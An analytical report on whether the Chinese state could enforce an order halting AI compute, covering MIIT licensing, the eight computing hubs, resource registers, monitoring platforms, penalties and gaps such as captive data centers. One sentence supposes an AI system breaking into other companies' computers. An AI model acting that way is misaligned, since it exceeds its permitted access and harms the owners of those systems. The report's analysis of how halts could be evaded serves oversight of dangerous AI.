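# China's licensing and state control of cloud and data-center operators

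## China's AI data centers and the authorities over them

China regulates the sale of data-center space and cloud computing as telecommunications. A company that offers either service to the public needs a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which also supervises the telephone and internet networks. Three state-owned firms, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, run the main networks and several of the largest clouds. Central planners steer new data centers towards eight regions known as computing hubs, and state-owned grid companies deliver most of the electricity.

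AI models train and run on compute, or processing capacity, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centers. The Chinese state therefore has several channels through which it could issue a halt order, which would require an operator to stop some or all of the computing it runs or hosts. The effect of such an order depends first on which part of the data center its recipient controls.

### The layers of AI compute

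An AI data center has five layers, and a different organisation may hold each of them.

A large cluster connects ten thousand or more computing chips, together with storage, over a fast internal network, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a study of AI infrastructure by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute. Chinese operators still depend to varying degrees on Nvidia, AMD and Intel for high-end processors, and also install domestic ones such as Huawei's Ascend.

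The building supplies racks, power and cooling. According to CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a report on the market for AI computing services, a data-center service rents out racks and floor space and leaves the customer to look after the hardware, while a cloud service, the next layer, sells computing by the hour on machines the provider manages. Renting space, power and connections to customers who own their machines is called colocation. A colocation operator can lock the door or switch off a rack, but ordinarily cannot log in to the servers and stop a particular job.

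Cloud software divides a pool of chips among customers and controls where their work runs, so the company operating the software can end a job remotely.

The network link is the fibre that connects the site to the outside world, usually over a state carrier's lines. A separate internal network connects the chips to each other and belongs to the cluster's owner. If someone cuts the fibre, the site loses its outside connection, but the chips can still communicate with each other.

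The last layer is electricity, which normally comes from the public grid, with on-site batteries and generators as backup. MIIT's 2026–2030 plan for the sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, encourages operators to take renewable power directly from the plants that generate it, so some sites may come to depend less on the grid.

### Who holds them

The state carriers own fibre, data centers and clouds, so they operate in more layers of the industry than anyone else. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) put the contracted scale of China Mobile's AI data centers alone at more than 7 gigawatts. Zhang Yuzhuo, who chairs the commission that holds the central government's stakes in its companies, said in February 2026 that those companies should be key providers of AI computing infrastructure, as China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reported.

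Private companies run the other big clouds. CAICT's report on AI computing services names six clouds that cover most of the market, three belonging to the carriers and three to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Data from the research firm Omdia, published in Compare the Cloud's *China's cloud market hits $14.7bn quarter*, put the three largest providers' share at 64 percent in the last quarter of 2025, with Alibaba alone at 37 percent. AI work is spread a little more widely because ByteDance and Baidu also have sizeable AI clouds, according to *China's AI Policies* by Jernite, Chen and colleagues. Even so, an order to all these providers would go to only eight companies. Market shares measure spending on rented computing, though, so they are a poor guide to the machines that companies keep for their own use.

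Colocation firms such as GDS and VNET lease data-center space to many of these operators. The distinction between the two groups is becoming less clear because carriers and cloud companies increasingly build their own sites or have them built to order.

AI companies may rent computing from a cloud provider, place their own servers in a colocation hall, or run a captive data center, which serves only the firm itself. The companies' ownership also varies. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traced shareholdings in five leading Chinese model developers, found that DeepSeek's founder holds 81.6 percent of its Chinese operating company, while government bodies account for 18.1 percent of Moonshot's. Tencent had invested in all five.

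Local governments build AI computing centers and broker access to computing capacity. More than 30 cities were developing such centers by late 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). Several cities and provinces also run platforms that find customers spare capacity on machines owned by other organizations. CAICT describes one in Shenzhen that draws on more than 130 pools of machines around the country. A start-up incubated by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used it to train its model on chips in Guizhou province. An order to the Shenzhen platform could stop further bookings like this, but whoever controls the Guizhou cluster would still have to stop the chips.

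### The authorities

No single body governs all five layers. The main ones divide them roughly as follows.

- MIIT licenses and supervises telecommunications, data-center and cloud services, and has a branch in each province, the communications administration, for local licensing, inspection and penalties.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, steers where data centers go and sets energy policy.
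- The National Data Administration (NDA) works with the NDRC on the national computing network, the programme to link data centers so that users can draw on capacity anywhere in the country.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data security and AI services offered to the public.
- The grid companies, chiefly State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, own the wires and connect each site to them. They are state enterprises and not regulators.

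The authorities' responsibilities overlap. MIIT issued the 2025 plan for connecting the country's computing facilities, *算力互联互通行动计划*, but based it on two earlier documents. One bears an NDRC file number and concerns East Data West Computing, the programme that directs data-center building towards the energy-rich west. The other is the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which MIIT issued in 2023 jointly with the central cyberspace office and other bodies.

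MIIT is the natural starting point for a halt order because it has the most direct authority over operators. Its 2026–2030 plan would add to that authority. The ministry intends to revise the catalogue of services that need a licence, rewrite its rules on network operation and extend automatic monitoring of computing facilities. The plan provides only for coordination on electricity. The CAC's authority covers services more than machines, so it could act against a public chatbot but has less power over a training run that serves no users yet.

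### How much compute there is

The official measure of China's AI data centers is intelligent computing capacity, counted in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. *名词解释*, the Beijing municipal government's glossary of data-center terms, equates this with the output of about two million ordinary laptops. MIIT's plan gives a capacity of 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025 and a target of 9,800 for 2030. Capacity had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to *工信部：适时研究进一步扩大增值电信业务开放试点* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) on an MIIT bureau head's remarks at a State Council Information Office press conference.

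"Intelligent" computing power here means the capacity of computer systems to train and run AI models, usually on graphics processors and other specialised chips, as defined in the white paper *2023 智能算力发展白皮书* (2023). It excludes general-purpose computing on ordinary processors. At the end of 2025, 284 data centers in Jiangsu province had 88.29 EFLOPS of computing power, of which 65.51 counted as intelligent, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

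The national computing total is hard to interpret without knowing the numerical precision used, because a chip performs more operations per second on shorter, less exact numbers. Tao gives the official count for June 2025, 788 EFLOPS, at 16-bit precision (FP16), the usual convention in China. MIIT's plan does not specify a precision for its 2030 target.

The figure also measures capacity, not work done. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reported that computing facilities nationwide were 71.4 percent utilised at the end of June 2026. If MIIT follows the definition in Beijing's glossary, that is the share of racks in use, and a rack can be in use while its chips do little work. According to CAICT's report on the cloud industry, *云计算产业发展研究报告（2026年）* (2026), training jobs on a thousand chips used less than 40 percent of their cluster's computing power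 until better scheduling raised that share above 60 percent.

Finally, official counts of computing capacity differ. MIIT's total for the end of June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS, but the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 for the same date, as Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. The difference is more than three times all the AI compute in Jiangsu. The count may also have become broader. MIIT's growth rates imply a total of about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025, which would have risen by half in the last three months of that year. It has grown by 16 to 19 percent in each quarter since. New machines could also explain the earlier jump.

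At that recent pace, China would pass its 2030 target in the second half of 2028. A halt order that covered every cluster in the country at the end of 2025 would, nine months later, have missed about 1,000 EFLOPS, nearly two-fifths of the total. The concentration of compute in a few places makes such an order easier to apply. The same data official said that the eight hubs hold nearly 90 percent of the country's AI compute.

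### What "halting compute" can mean

A government that orders a halt may be after any of four quite different results.

| Result | What stops | What can carry on | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new customers | New contracts and sign-ups | All work for existing customers | The operator, under pressure from its licensing authority |
| Disconnection from the network | Traffic into and out of the site | Computing inside the building | The carrier or the site operator |
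| Idle machines | The computing jobs | Power and cooling; a restart is quick | Whoever controls the cluster's software |
| Power off | All computing, once any backup supply is exhausted | Nothing, though saved data survive | The site operator or the grid company |

Disconnection is the easiest measure to misjudge, because from outside it looks like a complete shutdown. Suppose an AI company rents 10,000 chips in Inner Mongolia for an eight-week training run. Its engineers copy the training data and code to storage inside the cluster and start the job. The chips then repeatedly process their portions of the data and exchange results over the internal network, while the software adjusts the model and periodically saves a copy to the cluster's own disks. None of these steps uses the internet. If China Telecom cuts the fibre in the third week, the engineers in Beijing can no longer monitor the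 run, but it continues. Five weeks later, a finished model may be on a disk that somebody can carry out of the building.

A training run disconnected from its remote engineers could stall before it finishes. Chips fail often in clusters of this size, and a fault that a remote engineer could fix in ten minutes might stop the run if nobody on site can deal with it. Operators are working to remove this weakness because runs last weeks or months and interruptions are expensive. CAICT's cloud report describes how the large clouds now detect failing machines automatically, take them out of service and resume the job from its last saved copy. As these systems improve, a disconnected run will need its engineers less.

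Cutting the fibre link would stop training runs that fetch their data from another site or are spread over several data centers. China Telecom and Huawei have tested training across data centers over distances of around 100 kilometres, with delays of 1.1 milliseconds, according to CAICT. Disconnection would also immediately cut off inference, the running of finished models for users, because the users are elsewhere. The share of China's AI compute used for inference is unclear. According to the same CAICT report, training accounts for over 70 percent of current demand, but the report also cites a forecast by the market researcher IDC that inference would take 72.6 percent of China's AI compute by 2025.

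Cutting the power stops both training and inference, but the company loses only the training work done since the last saved copy. It can resume from that copy when the electricity returns, or on another cluster if it can get the copy out. To make a halt last, the authorities would have to control the saved data as well as the chips.

Anyone judging whether an order from Beijing would stop a particular block of compute therefore has a series of questions to answer:

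1. Where are the machines, and does the state know who runs them?
2. Does the operator need a licence, and what can officials do to one that works without it?
3. If licensing law is too slow or too narrow, which emergency powers reach networks and AI systems?
4. Would the operator obey, given who owns it and what influence the Communist Party has inside it?
5. If it stalled, who could cut the electricity?
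6. Does the answer change when the cloud carries a foreign brand and a Chinese partner runs it?
7. How fast has Beijing moved against technology companies before?
8. How much compute is hidden, captive or abroad, where the order might not reach it?
9. Could a court or any other body in China hold the order up, and would a democracy's institutions do more?

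## How the state locates and schedules computing capacity

To send a halt order, officials need to know which machines exist, where they are and who runs them. China has gathered much of this information as a by-product of industrial planning. Since 2021 the central government has steered large data centers towards chosen regions, and since 2025 MIIT has been building a register of computing resources so that customers can find spare capacity. These records would also help officials draw up a shutdown list.

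### The eight computing hubs

East Data West Computing was a response to the distance between China's computing capacity and its renewable energy. In 2022 about 80 percent of the country's compute was in the east, near customers, while 70 percent of its renewable energy was in the west, according to Irene and Nick's article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The NDRC, MIIT, the CAC and the National Energy Administration outlined the programme in May 2021, and the government launched it in February 2022. One attraction of the west was cheap land, which in Ningxia, in the north-west, cost about a twelfth of the Beijing price in 2021, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Latest National Infrastructure Project Spotlights Computing Capabilities*. The planners also hoped that data centers would bring investment and jobs to poorer provinces.

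Each of the eight hubs covers a whole region. Four are in the interior: Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. A fifth joins Chengdu and Chongqing, the two biggest cities of western China. The other three surround the richest cities of the east: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macau area. Planners have marked out ten smaller clusters within the hubs for dense data-center construction.

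In December 2023 the NDA, the NDRC and three other authorities issued a plan to link the hubs into a national computing network, as Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported. According to *算力调度政策全文发布，五大亮点值得关注* (2024), a summary for investors by the brokerage Soochow Securities, the plan aimed to put more than 60 percent of new capacity inside the hubs by the end of 2025 and barred new large data centers outside them "in principle", a phrase that leaves room for exceptions. By the end of March 2026 the hubs held more than 80 percent of the country's intelligent (AI) computing capacity, according to the People's Daily article *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026).

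That share only partly narrows the search, because a machine "in a hub" could be on a campus in the Inner Mongolian grassland or in a rented data hall outside Shanghai.

Irene and Nick go further and argue that the westward plan is more a slogan than a working system. They list Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu as having the most capacity in CAICT's 2025 data, and only two of the top ten places, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, are in the west. They think the planners misjudged the economics. The NDRC justified the programme by pointing out that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, but chips and construction cost far more than operations do. ChinaTalk estimates that electricity makes up only about 5 percent of a 400-megawatt site's total cost over three years. Skilled staff are also scarce in the west. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5 percent of data-center workers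 were in north, east and south China.

This is a good argument against the word "west", but the hubs are still a useful guide to where the machines are, since eight of the ten places on the ChinaTalk list lie in hub regions, all except Shanxi and Shandong. The western share may also have grown since. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has passed 125 EFLOPS of computing power, 96 percent of it for AI, according to Lian Peng (廉鹏, 2026). That is about 120 EFLOPS of AI compute, nearly twice what all of Jiangsu reported at the end of 2025. The comparison is only rough, because Lian's article is an admiring profile and local governments have reasons to report large numbers.

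### Registering computing resources

The interconnection plan that MIIT issued in May 2025, *算力互联互通行动计划*, goes some way towards giving officials the names and addresses of computing facilities, not just their regions. Its purpose is commercial. In a June 2025 commentary on the plan, the ministry's information and communications bureau said that customers should be able to find, schedule and use computing power as conveniently as water or electricity.

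The system has one national node, a set of regional nodes and a set of industry nodes. A node here is an online service that registers computing resources and matches them with customers. The official construction plan for the nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026), describes how a provider joins:

1. The provider, for example a data-center company, registers with a node's service center and verifies its identity.
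2. The node's software issues a unique identifier for the resource. Under MIIT's plan, the code records the owner, industry, location, type and specification. It can describe a physical AI cluster, but also a virtual machine or a software interface.
3. The provider files the identifier with the national node, and the regional node adds it to its register.
4. The provider connects its own systems to the node through a standard interface, which lets the node check what capacity is available.
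5. Monitoring software collects operating data from the provider, the platforms that resell its capacity and the applications that run on it. The node passes these data up to the national level.

Companies build and run the parts of a regional node that serve the market, such as the service center and the search tools. The province's communications administration builds the identifier and monitoring systems itself, which the construction plan describes as part of the administration's supervisory role. A provincial regulator could therefore look up a cluster's owner without asking a company.

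The regulators also have some control over the companies that run nodes. When Shanghai invited applications in March 2026 to run industry nodes, it required operators to hold the relevant telecommunications licences, unless they were public institutions. MIIT makes the final selection.

The register is still far from complete. MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes by June 2026, according to a September report in the Economic Information Daily, a newspaper owned by Xinhua, but approval does not mean that a node's register is complete. The ministry's plan aimed to connect the leading computing companies by 2026 and to cover "basically" the whole country by 2028.

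The system in MIIT's computing power connectivity plan would cover only "public" computing resources, a term the plan does not define. *Plan to Promote Computing Power Connectivity* (Liang and Cui, 2025), an English summary of the plan for Science and Technology Daily, uses the same phrase. Since the plan refers to the public computing resources of leading companies, "public" probably means capacity offered to outside customers, whoever owns it. On that reading, the system would include Alibaba's rentable cloud but not a cluster that Alibaba keeps for training its own models. Neither MIIT's plan nor the construction plan sets a penalty for staying out. Providers join mainly to reach customers, so a firm with no capacity to sell has little reason to join.

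### Two monitoring systems

Two separate systems monitor computing capacity across the country, and they answer to different authorities.

The NDRC and the NDA have a test platform for their national computing network. A screen in its monitoring room at the Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, shows the distribution, workload and utilisation of AI compute by region. In June 2026 the platform covered the ten clusters inside the hubs and some places outside them, Wang and Wu reported. Together these had 1,370 EFLOPS, or about 72 percent of the national total. By late August the figure was 1,450 EFLOPS, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026).

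MIIT's system, the China Computing Platform, links platforms that the provinces run. Ten provinces had connected by August 2025, and all 31 provinces, regions and municipalities of the mainland had by September 2026, according to the ministry's newspaper, People's Posts and Telecommunications News. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said that the country could now measure its computing capacity and monitor it in operation, Xinhua reported. Xinhua acknowledged that this was needed because capacity was scattered, nobody had a clear total and monitoring lagged behind events.

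The two coverage claims are hard to compare because the NDRC and NDA count computing power, while MIIT counts provinces. A province can connect its platform even if many of its clusters send no data to that platform. MIIT has announced billions of monitoring records, but not what share of machines supplies them.

By a rough estimate, the NDRC and NDA platform monitors around three-fifths of the country's AI compute. Its 1,450 EFLOPS is 66 percent of MIIT's June total of 2,185 EFLOPS, and both figures use 16-bit precision. But the platform's figure is two months newer, and capacity grew quickly over the summer. If capacity rose steadily between MIIT's June and September totals, it was about 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of August, which lowers the share to 59 percent. The other June count, 2,400 EFLOPS, gives 60 percent even without a correction for the date. The definitions may also differ, since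 officials have not explained whether a cluster counts as monitored once its owner has reported its size or only when it sends live data.

Coverage also seems to be falling. The monitored total rose by about 6 percent between early June and late August, while national capacity was growing by 16 to 19 percent a quarter. New clusters are apparently starting up faster than the platform can connect them. Some of the unmonitored capacity is inside the hubs. If the hubs held more than 80 percent of AI compute in the spring and the platform covered 72 percent, including some machines elsewhere, then roughly a tenth of the hubs' capacity was outside the platform.

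Officials describe both national systems as automatic or real-time, but local feeds can be simpler. The technical manual for Xiamen's city scheduling platform (2025) begins with an interface for reporting indicators once a day. Daily reports are enough for planning but less useful for checking whether a cluster stopped an hour ago. Companies that submit their own figures can also submit false ones.

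### Moving work between machines

Both authorities want to go beyond monitoring and schedule computing nationally, which means choosing where a job should run and sending it there. More than 20 scheduling organisations had joined the NDRC and NDA platform by August 2026. Unified scheduling is still listed as a next step for MIIT's platform. Local efforts began small. A policy from Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) set a target of at least 1 EFLOPS of schedulable AI compute across more than four facilities by the end of 2023.

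Distance is one obstacle to using western data centers. Beijing wanted network delays of no more than 20 milliseconds, but many of these centers missed that target, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* (2025), which drew on Reuters reporting. According to MIIT data reported by the news site Huanqiu in 2023, one-way delays between the hubs had already fallen below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2022. Both accounts can be right, because a fast line between hubs does not help a center whose own connection is slow. Delay matters for a chatbot or remote surgery but hardly at all for a training run that lasts weeks, which is one reason planners regard the western hubs as suitable for training.

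Incompatible chips are a harder problem. Nvidia's chips use the CUDA programming system, while Huawei's Ascend chips use CANN, so engineers have to adapt a job's code before a scheduler can move it from one to the other. MIIT's plan calls for shared software libraries and for training runs that combine different chips, so the ministry evidently regards the problem as unsolved.

Many of the machines have also stood idle. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that many centers were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity and that developers had scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Irene and Nick cite a Science and Technology Daily report on a center more than 20 kilometres outside a western city, where fewer than half the racks were in use and the installed servers ran at less than 30 percent of capacity. Even so, the best chips are scarce. Fang Lei, chairman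 of the computing company 九章云极, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that most customers other than developers of foundation models use less than 20 percent of their GPU capacity in a single business application.

Officials acknowledge the waste and say better matching of supply with demand will fix it. MIIT's commentary on the interconnection plan lists low utilisation, incompatible machines and poor matching as the problems the plan should solve. The NDRC has also tightened its reviews of new projects and banned small computing facilities funded by local governments, according to Tom's Hardware. Xinhua reported that the State Council, China's cabinet, called for orderly building, stronger monitoring and scheduling, and a larger role for the market at a meeting in September 2026.

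The most striking evidence for the official view comes from Zhengzhou, where a core node of the national supercomputing network runs tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerator cards. Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of the node's operator, told a newspaper in July 2026 that moving work between centers had raised utilization across the network from under 50 percent to full load. He has an interest in saying so, and a network of mostly domestic chips avoids much of the compatibility problem.

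These weaknesses make computing capacity harder to share but no harder to switch off, since cutting the power shuts off any chip. Incompatibility might even make a partial halt more effective, because a company that lost its Nvidia cluster could not quickly resume work on Huawei chips. Idle capacity makes a partial halt less effective, because displaced customers could move their work to it.

### Scheduling is not stopping

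None of the main documents behind these platforms gives them the power to suspend a job or close a site. Three passages in MIIT's plan come close, but in context all three are about keeping the service running. The plan calls for common rules on how providers connect to the system and "exit" from it, as part of a set of procedures for connecting resources. It also calls for contingency plans and emergency drills alongside backup systems, and for "unified control" of computing and network resources in a passage on managing the two together. The construction plan for the nodes lists "security control" alongside measures such as vulnerability scanning and risk assessment. A determined regulator might interpret any of these phrases more broadly, but none is accompanied by grounds for suspension, a procedure for it or an official authorised to order it.

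The documents describe a way to match buyers and sellers of computing capacity. A user submits a request, the service center searches the available machines and network routes, and the platform arranges the job.

In practice, a scheduling platform could still partly enforce a halt. Like the Shenzhen platform, it could refuse new bookings, and it can usually cancel jobs that its own software has sent to a cluster. But it controls only the work that passes through it. An AI company that rents 10,000 chips directly from a cloud provider for two months doesn't need a public scheduler, and neither does a firm that trains on its own machines. Scheduling platforms are probably least able to stop the largest training runs.

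The platforms would be more useful for preparing an order and checking on it afterwards. If the government decided to halt every large AI cluster in Inner Mongolia, officials could search the register by location, type and specification to find the owners. The region's communications administration could then contact each operator. Over the following hours or days, the monitoring data might show which clusters were still busy. The data would be less useful if the order covered only certain AI models, because workload and utilisation figures show how heavily the chips are being used, not what they are computing.

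If the order covered only some clusters, the scheduling network could undermine it. The network is designed to find spare machines for anyone who needs them, so a company that lost its chips in Inner Mongolia could use the same platforms to book replacements in Guizhou. To prevent that, officials would have to block the customer as well as the cluster, on every platform and at every cloud provider that might sell it capacity. They would need legal authority over those platforms and providers, which the platforms' own rules do not provide.

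## Operating licences for data centers and cloud services

The legal authority that the scheduling platforms lack could come from the licence that an operator needs to do business.

The rules are in three texts. The State Council's Telecommunications Regulations, issued in 2000 and revised in 2014 and 2016, forbid anyone to run a telecommunications business without a licence and set most of the penalties. MIIT's *Administrative Measures on Telecommunications Business Permits* (2017, "the licensing measures") cover applications, inspections and renewals. A catalogue attached to the regulations lists the services that count as telecommunications business. All three texts concern companies that sell services to others, which leaves a large gap for companies that run AI chips for their own use.

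### Which services need a licence

The regulations separate basic services, which provide the public networks, from value-added services, which run on them. A company running basic services must be at least 51 percent state-owned. Data-center and cloud operators need only a value-added licence, which private companies can hold.

MIIT's *Classification Catalogue of Telecommunications Services (Version 2015)* lists data centers under code B11. The definition covers housing, maintaining and managing users' servers in a machine room, as well as leasing out servers, databases, storage space and bandwidth. A company therefore needs a B11 licence, usually called an IDC licence, whether it houses customers' servers or rents out its own.

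Cloud computing joined the catalogue in 2015 as "Internet resource collaboration services", an addition that the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016) listed among the main changes. The definition, which doesn't mention clouds, covers storage and the development, deployment and running of internet applications, supplied over a network from shared data-center equipment, at any time and in whatever quantity the user needs. MIIT put this under B11 instead of giving it its own code, so a cloud provider needs the same type of licence as a data-center operator. The licences differ only in a bracketed remark, which the regulator adds if a company may sell only cloud services, or everything except cloud services, according to 陈, 董 and colleagues (2020) in *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（二）*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. A licence without a remark covers both.

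Several neighbouring categories matter less for a halt:

- Content delivery (B12) means keeping copies of web content on servers in many places so that it loads faster. It was part of the data-center category until 2015.
- Internet access (B14) means connecting customers to the internet's main lines. Some data-center operators hold this licence as well as B11.
- Online data processing (B21) and information services (B25) cover transaction systems, search engines, messaging and other online platforms.

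Losing a B14 licence would disconnect an operator's customers but would not stop its chips.

### From application to renewal

The location of an operator's machine rooms determines who grants its licence. An operator with rooms in one province applies to that province's communications administration, even if its customers are elsewhere, and an operator with rooms in several provinces applies to MIIT. According to 陈 and colleagues, companies can apply for data-center business only city by city. A national operator's licence is therefore partly a list of cities, which would make it convenient to halt the business in some cities and not others. Normally, though, the operator itself asks to remove a city, after making arrangements for its customers there.

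The licensing measures require registered capital of 1 million yuan (about $140,000) to operate in one province and 10 million yuan to operate in more than one, far less than an AI cluster costs. The applicant must be a company with suitable staff, premises and technical plans. Neither it nor its main investors and managers may be on the regulator's blacklist. Foreign investors face ownership limits in most of the country.

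The physical conditions are stricter. *What is China's B11 (IDC) License and Who Needs One?* (Sabio, 2025), a guide from a company that sells licensing help, lists a machine room of at least 300 square metres, at least ten technical staff and power supplies from two different substations. The operator also needs 30 minutes of battery power and generators that can run the site until grid power returns. MIIT's licensing process thus requires data centers to install equipment that would help them keep running during a power cut.

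Applicants must build the data center before they apply, and they may not sell anything from it until they receive the licence. The regulations give officials 60 days to decide. Sabio estimates 60 to 90 working days, or up to six months for a complicated case.

Before applying, the company must also pass a technical evaluation of four management systems. One registers websites, internet addresses and domain names, another tracks the network resources each customer uses, a third monitors information security, and a fourth monitors whether the machine room is running safely. *YD/T 2432-2012* (2012), an industry standard, specifies the interface for the platform that manages network resources, and another, *YD/T 2406-2017* (2017), specifies the tests for the security system.

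The licensing measures require companies that provide access services to connect their management systems to the regulator's, report data regularly, verify their customers' identities, and cut off illegal websites when the regulator tells them to. These requirements suit the policing of websites, and they would help an official find out which customers were using a particular building. But the duty to cut off websites doesn't cover a training run, which doesn't involve one, and the measures contain no equivalent duty to stop a customer's computing job.

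A licensed operator reports to the regulator in the first quarter of each year on its business, network construction, staff changes, service quality and security. Officials can check the report against documents, visit the site or monitor the network. They also carry out random inspections, which must not disrupt normal business.

A licence lasts five years, and the operator must apply to renew it at least 90 days before it expires. Refusing renewals would halt compute slowly, because fewer than 2 percent of licences expire in any month if expiry dates are spread evenly. The measures also allow refusal only if the operator applied late or never started the business.

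Leaving the business is also slow. An operator that wants to close must show that it has settled matters with its customers, give 30 days' public notice and then wait up to 60 days for officials to decide. The regulations forbid operators to suspend a customer's service without a proper reason. A written order from MIIT would presumably qualify, but an operator that cut off its customers after an informal telephone call would have less protection if they complained.

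### The penalties

The table sets out the sanctions in rising order of severity, combining the regulations with the licensing measures.

| Sanction | Main grounds | Amount or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correction order and warning | Failing to cooperate with supervision; not connecting management systems; supplying an unlicensed firm; filing a false annual report | An optional fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan |
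| Lower fine | Revealing the content of customers' communications; refusing to pay fees for telecommunications resources | Loss of the illegal income, plus one to three times that amount; 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the income is below 10,000 |
| Higher fine | Operating without a licence or beyond its scope; cutting off access without permission | Loss of the illegal income, plus three to five times that amount; 100,000 to 1 million yuan if the income is below 50,000 |
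| Suspension of business "for rectification" | Serious cases of the offences in the two rows above, and of some others, such as unfair competition | The operator must stop doing business; the regulations set no time limit |
| Revocation of the licence | Serious breaches of the bans on illegal content, on harming network or information security, and on disrupting the telecommunications market | Loss of the licence and at least three years on the blacklist |

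These rules punish operating without a licence much more heavily than disobeying an instruction. Suppose Inner Mongolia's communications administration tells a licensed operator to idle a cluster of 10,000 chips, and the operator refuses. If the instruction rests only on the general duty to cooperate with supervision, the maximum penalty under the licensing measures is a warning and a fine of 30,000 yuan, a little over $4,000. An operator renting out the chips at $2 an hour each earns that in about a quarter of an hour. A company that had made 100 million yuan from renting out the same chips without a licence would forfeit all of it and pay a further fine of 300 to 500 million yuan. Other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, carry separate penalties, which the regulator applies instead where they cover the same conduct.

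Suspension is the sanction closest to a halt order, but it applies to the operator's business rather than to the computing itself. The difference is small for a cloud provider, which sells computing and would have to stop its customers' jobs to stop selling it. The effect on a colocation operator is less clear. It might only have to stop signing new contracts, or it might have to switch off machines belonging to customers who had done nothing wrong. The regulations don't define suspension precisely enough to settle this.

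Revocation has a similar weakness, because an operator that loses its licence must still make proper arrangements for its customers, which could mean weeks of moving data and servers. However, carriers may not supply network access to a company that runs a telecommunications business without a licence, and the regulator notifies them of every penalty, so the operator would lose its network access if it tried to continue trading. The blacklist keeps it from starting again under another name, because it covers the company's main managers as well as the company, and no company run by a blacklisted manager can obtain a licence.

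None of these sanctions lets MIIT itself enter a building and turn off the machines. If an operator neither appeals against a penalty nor complies with it, MIIT has to ask a court to enforce it.

### Danger without a breach

All the penalties in the table require a breach. A government worried about a dangerous AI system might not find one, because the operator could be fully licensed, report honestly and pay its fees on time.

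The regulations broadly ban using telecommunications networks to endanger national security or the public interest, but the chapter on penalties sets no penalty for violating that article. It refers instead to longer lists of forbidden acts, and one list ends with "other acts" that endanger network or information security. A regulator could use this phrase against an AI system that was breaking into other companies' computers. The phrase fits much less well with a training run that touches no outside network, however dangerous the finished model might be.

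Only one article in the regulations applies to emergencies rather than misconduct. It allows MIIT, with the State Council's approval, to take control of telecommunications facilities during a major natural disaster or similar emergency. The purpose is to keep important communications running, not to shut them down.

MIIT could use operators' licences to require them to stop AI workloads within, say, an hour of an official notice. Each licence has an annex in which the regulator can set special requirements for the operator's conduct, and the operator reports every year on how it has met them. With this duty in place, a refusal would breach the licence, and nobody would have to prove that the workload was dangerous. The ordinary fine for breaching a licence is tiny, but a regulator might argue that an operator running forbidden workloads had exceeded the scope of its licence, which would allow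 higher fines and suspension. The regulations and measures do not settle whether that argument is valid, or whether officials can add such a duty partway through a licence's term.

China's general Administrative Licensing Law, which is separate from the telecommunications rules, also lets an authority change or withdraw a valid licence in the public interest if the law or circumstances on which the licence was based have changed substantially. The authority doesn't need to show misconduct, but it must compensate the holder for its losses. This is the nearest thing in licensing law to a public-safety ground. But like revocation, withdrawal takes away the right to sell a service.

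### Who can run AI chips without a licence

The clearest gap is the captive data center. The catalogue defines B11 as services provided to users, and the regulations require the owner of a private network to get a licence only if it sells telecommunications services. A company that trains its own models on its own machines in its own building sells no such services, so it has no IDC licence for regulators to revoke. Its clusters are probably missing from MIIT's register as well.

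A company may also need a licence for only some of its computing. Alibaba needs one to rent out its cloud, and a suspension would stop those rentals. As the rules are worded, a suspension would not stop Alibaba's own engineers from using their clusters, and the company could even move internal training jobs onto the chips its customers had vacated. In practice, Alibaba would be unlikely to try this, since the regulator could keep its cloud business closed indefinitely. An AI developer with no cloud business has much less to fear from the same regulator.

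The catalogue does not specify whether a sister company counts as a "user". If one subsidiary in a corporate group owns the data center and another trains models there and pays to use the chips, the group could argue that it is only serving itself.

Chip rental is easier to classify. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole physical servers without the provider's cloud software on top. The catalogue lists server leasing under B11, so the provider needs a licence. Gong and Luo, lawyers at the international firm Bird & Bird, read the catalogue the same way in their guide *Navigating Regulatory Regime of Data Centres in China (I)*. *互联网数据中心客户数据安全保护实施指引* (2025), guidance on protecting data-center customers' data, also counts model training and the scheduling of computing power as data-center services if the operator provides them for customers.

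The provider may also be able to carry out a halt. In a 2025 rental contract, a Beijing company called 澜启智算 agreed to supply a research institute in Shenzhen with graphics processors, bandwidth and storage for one month, and to shut down and restart the servers whenever the institute asked. Such a supplier could do the same at a regulator's request. B11 might not cover a supplier that delivered the chips to the customer's own building, because the definition depends on the use of a machine room. A company that only leases out equipment could reasonably claim that it runs no data center.

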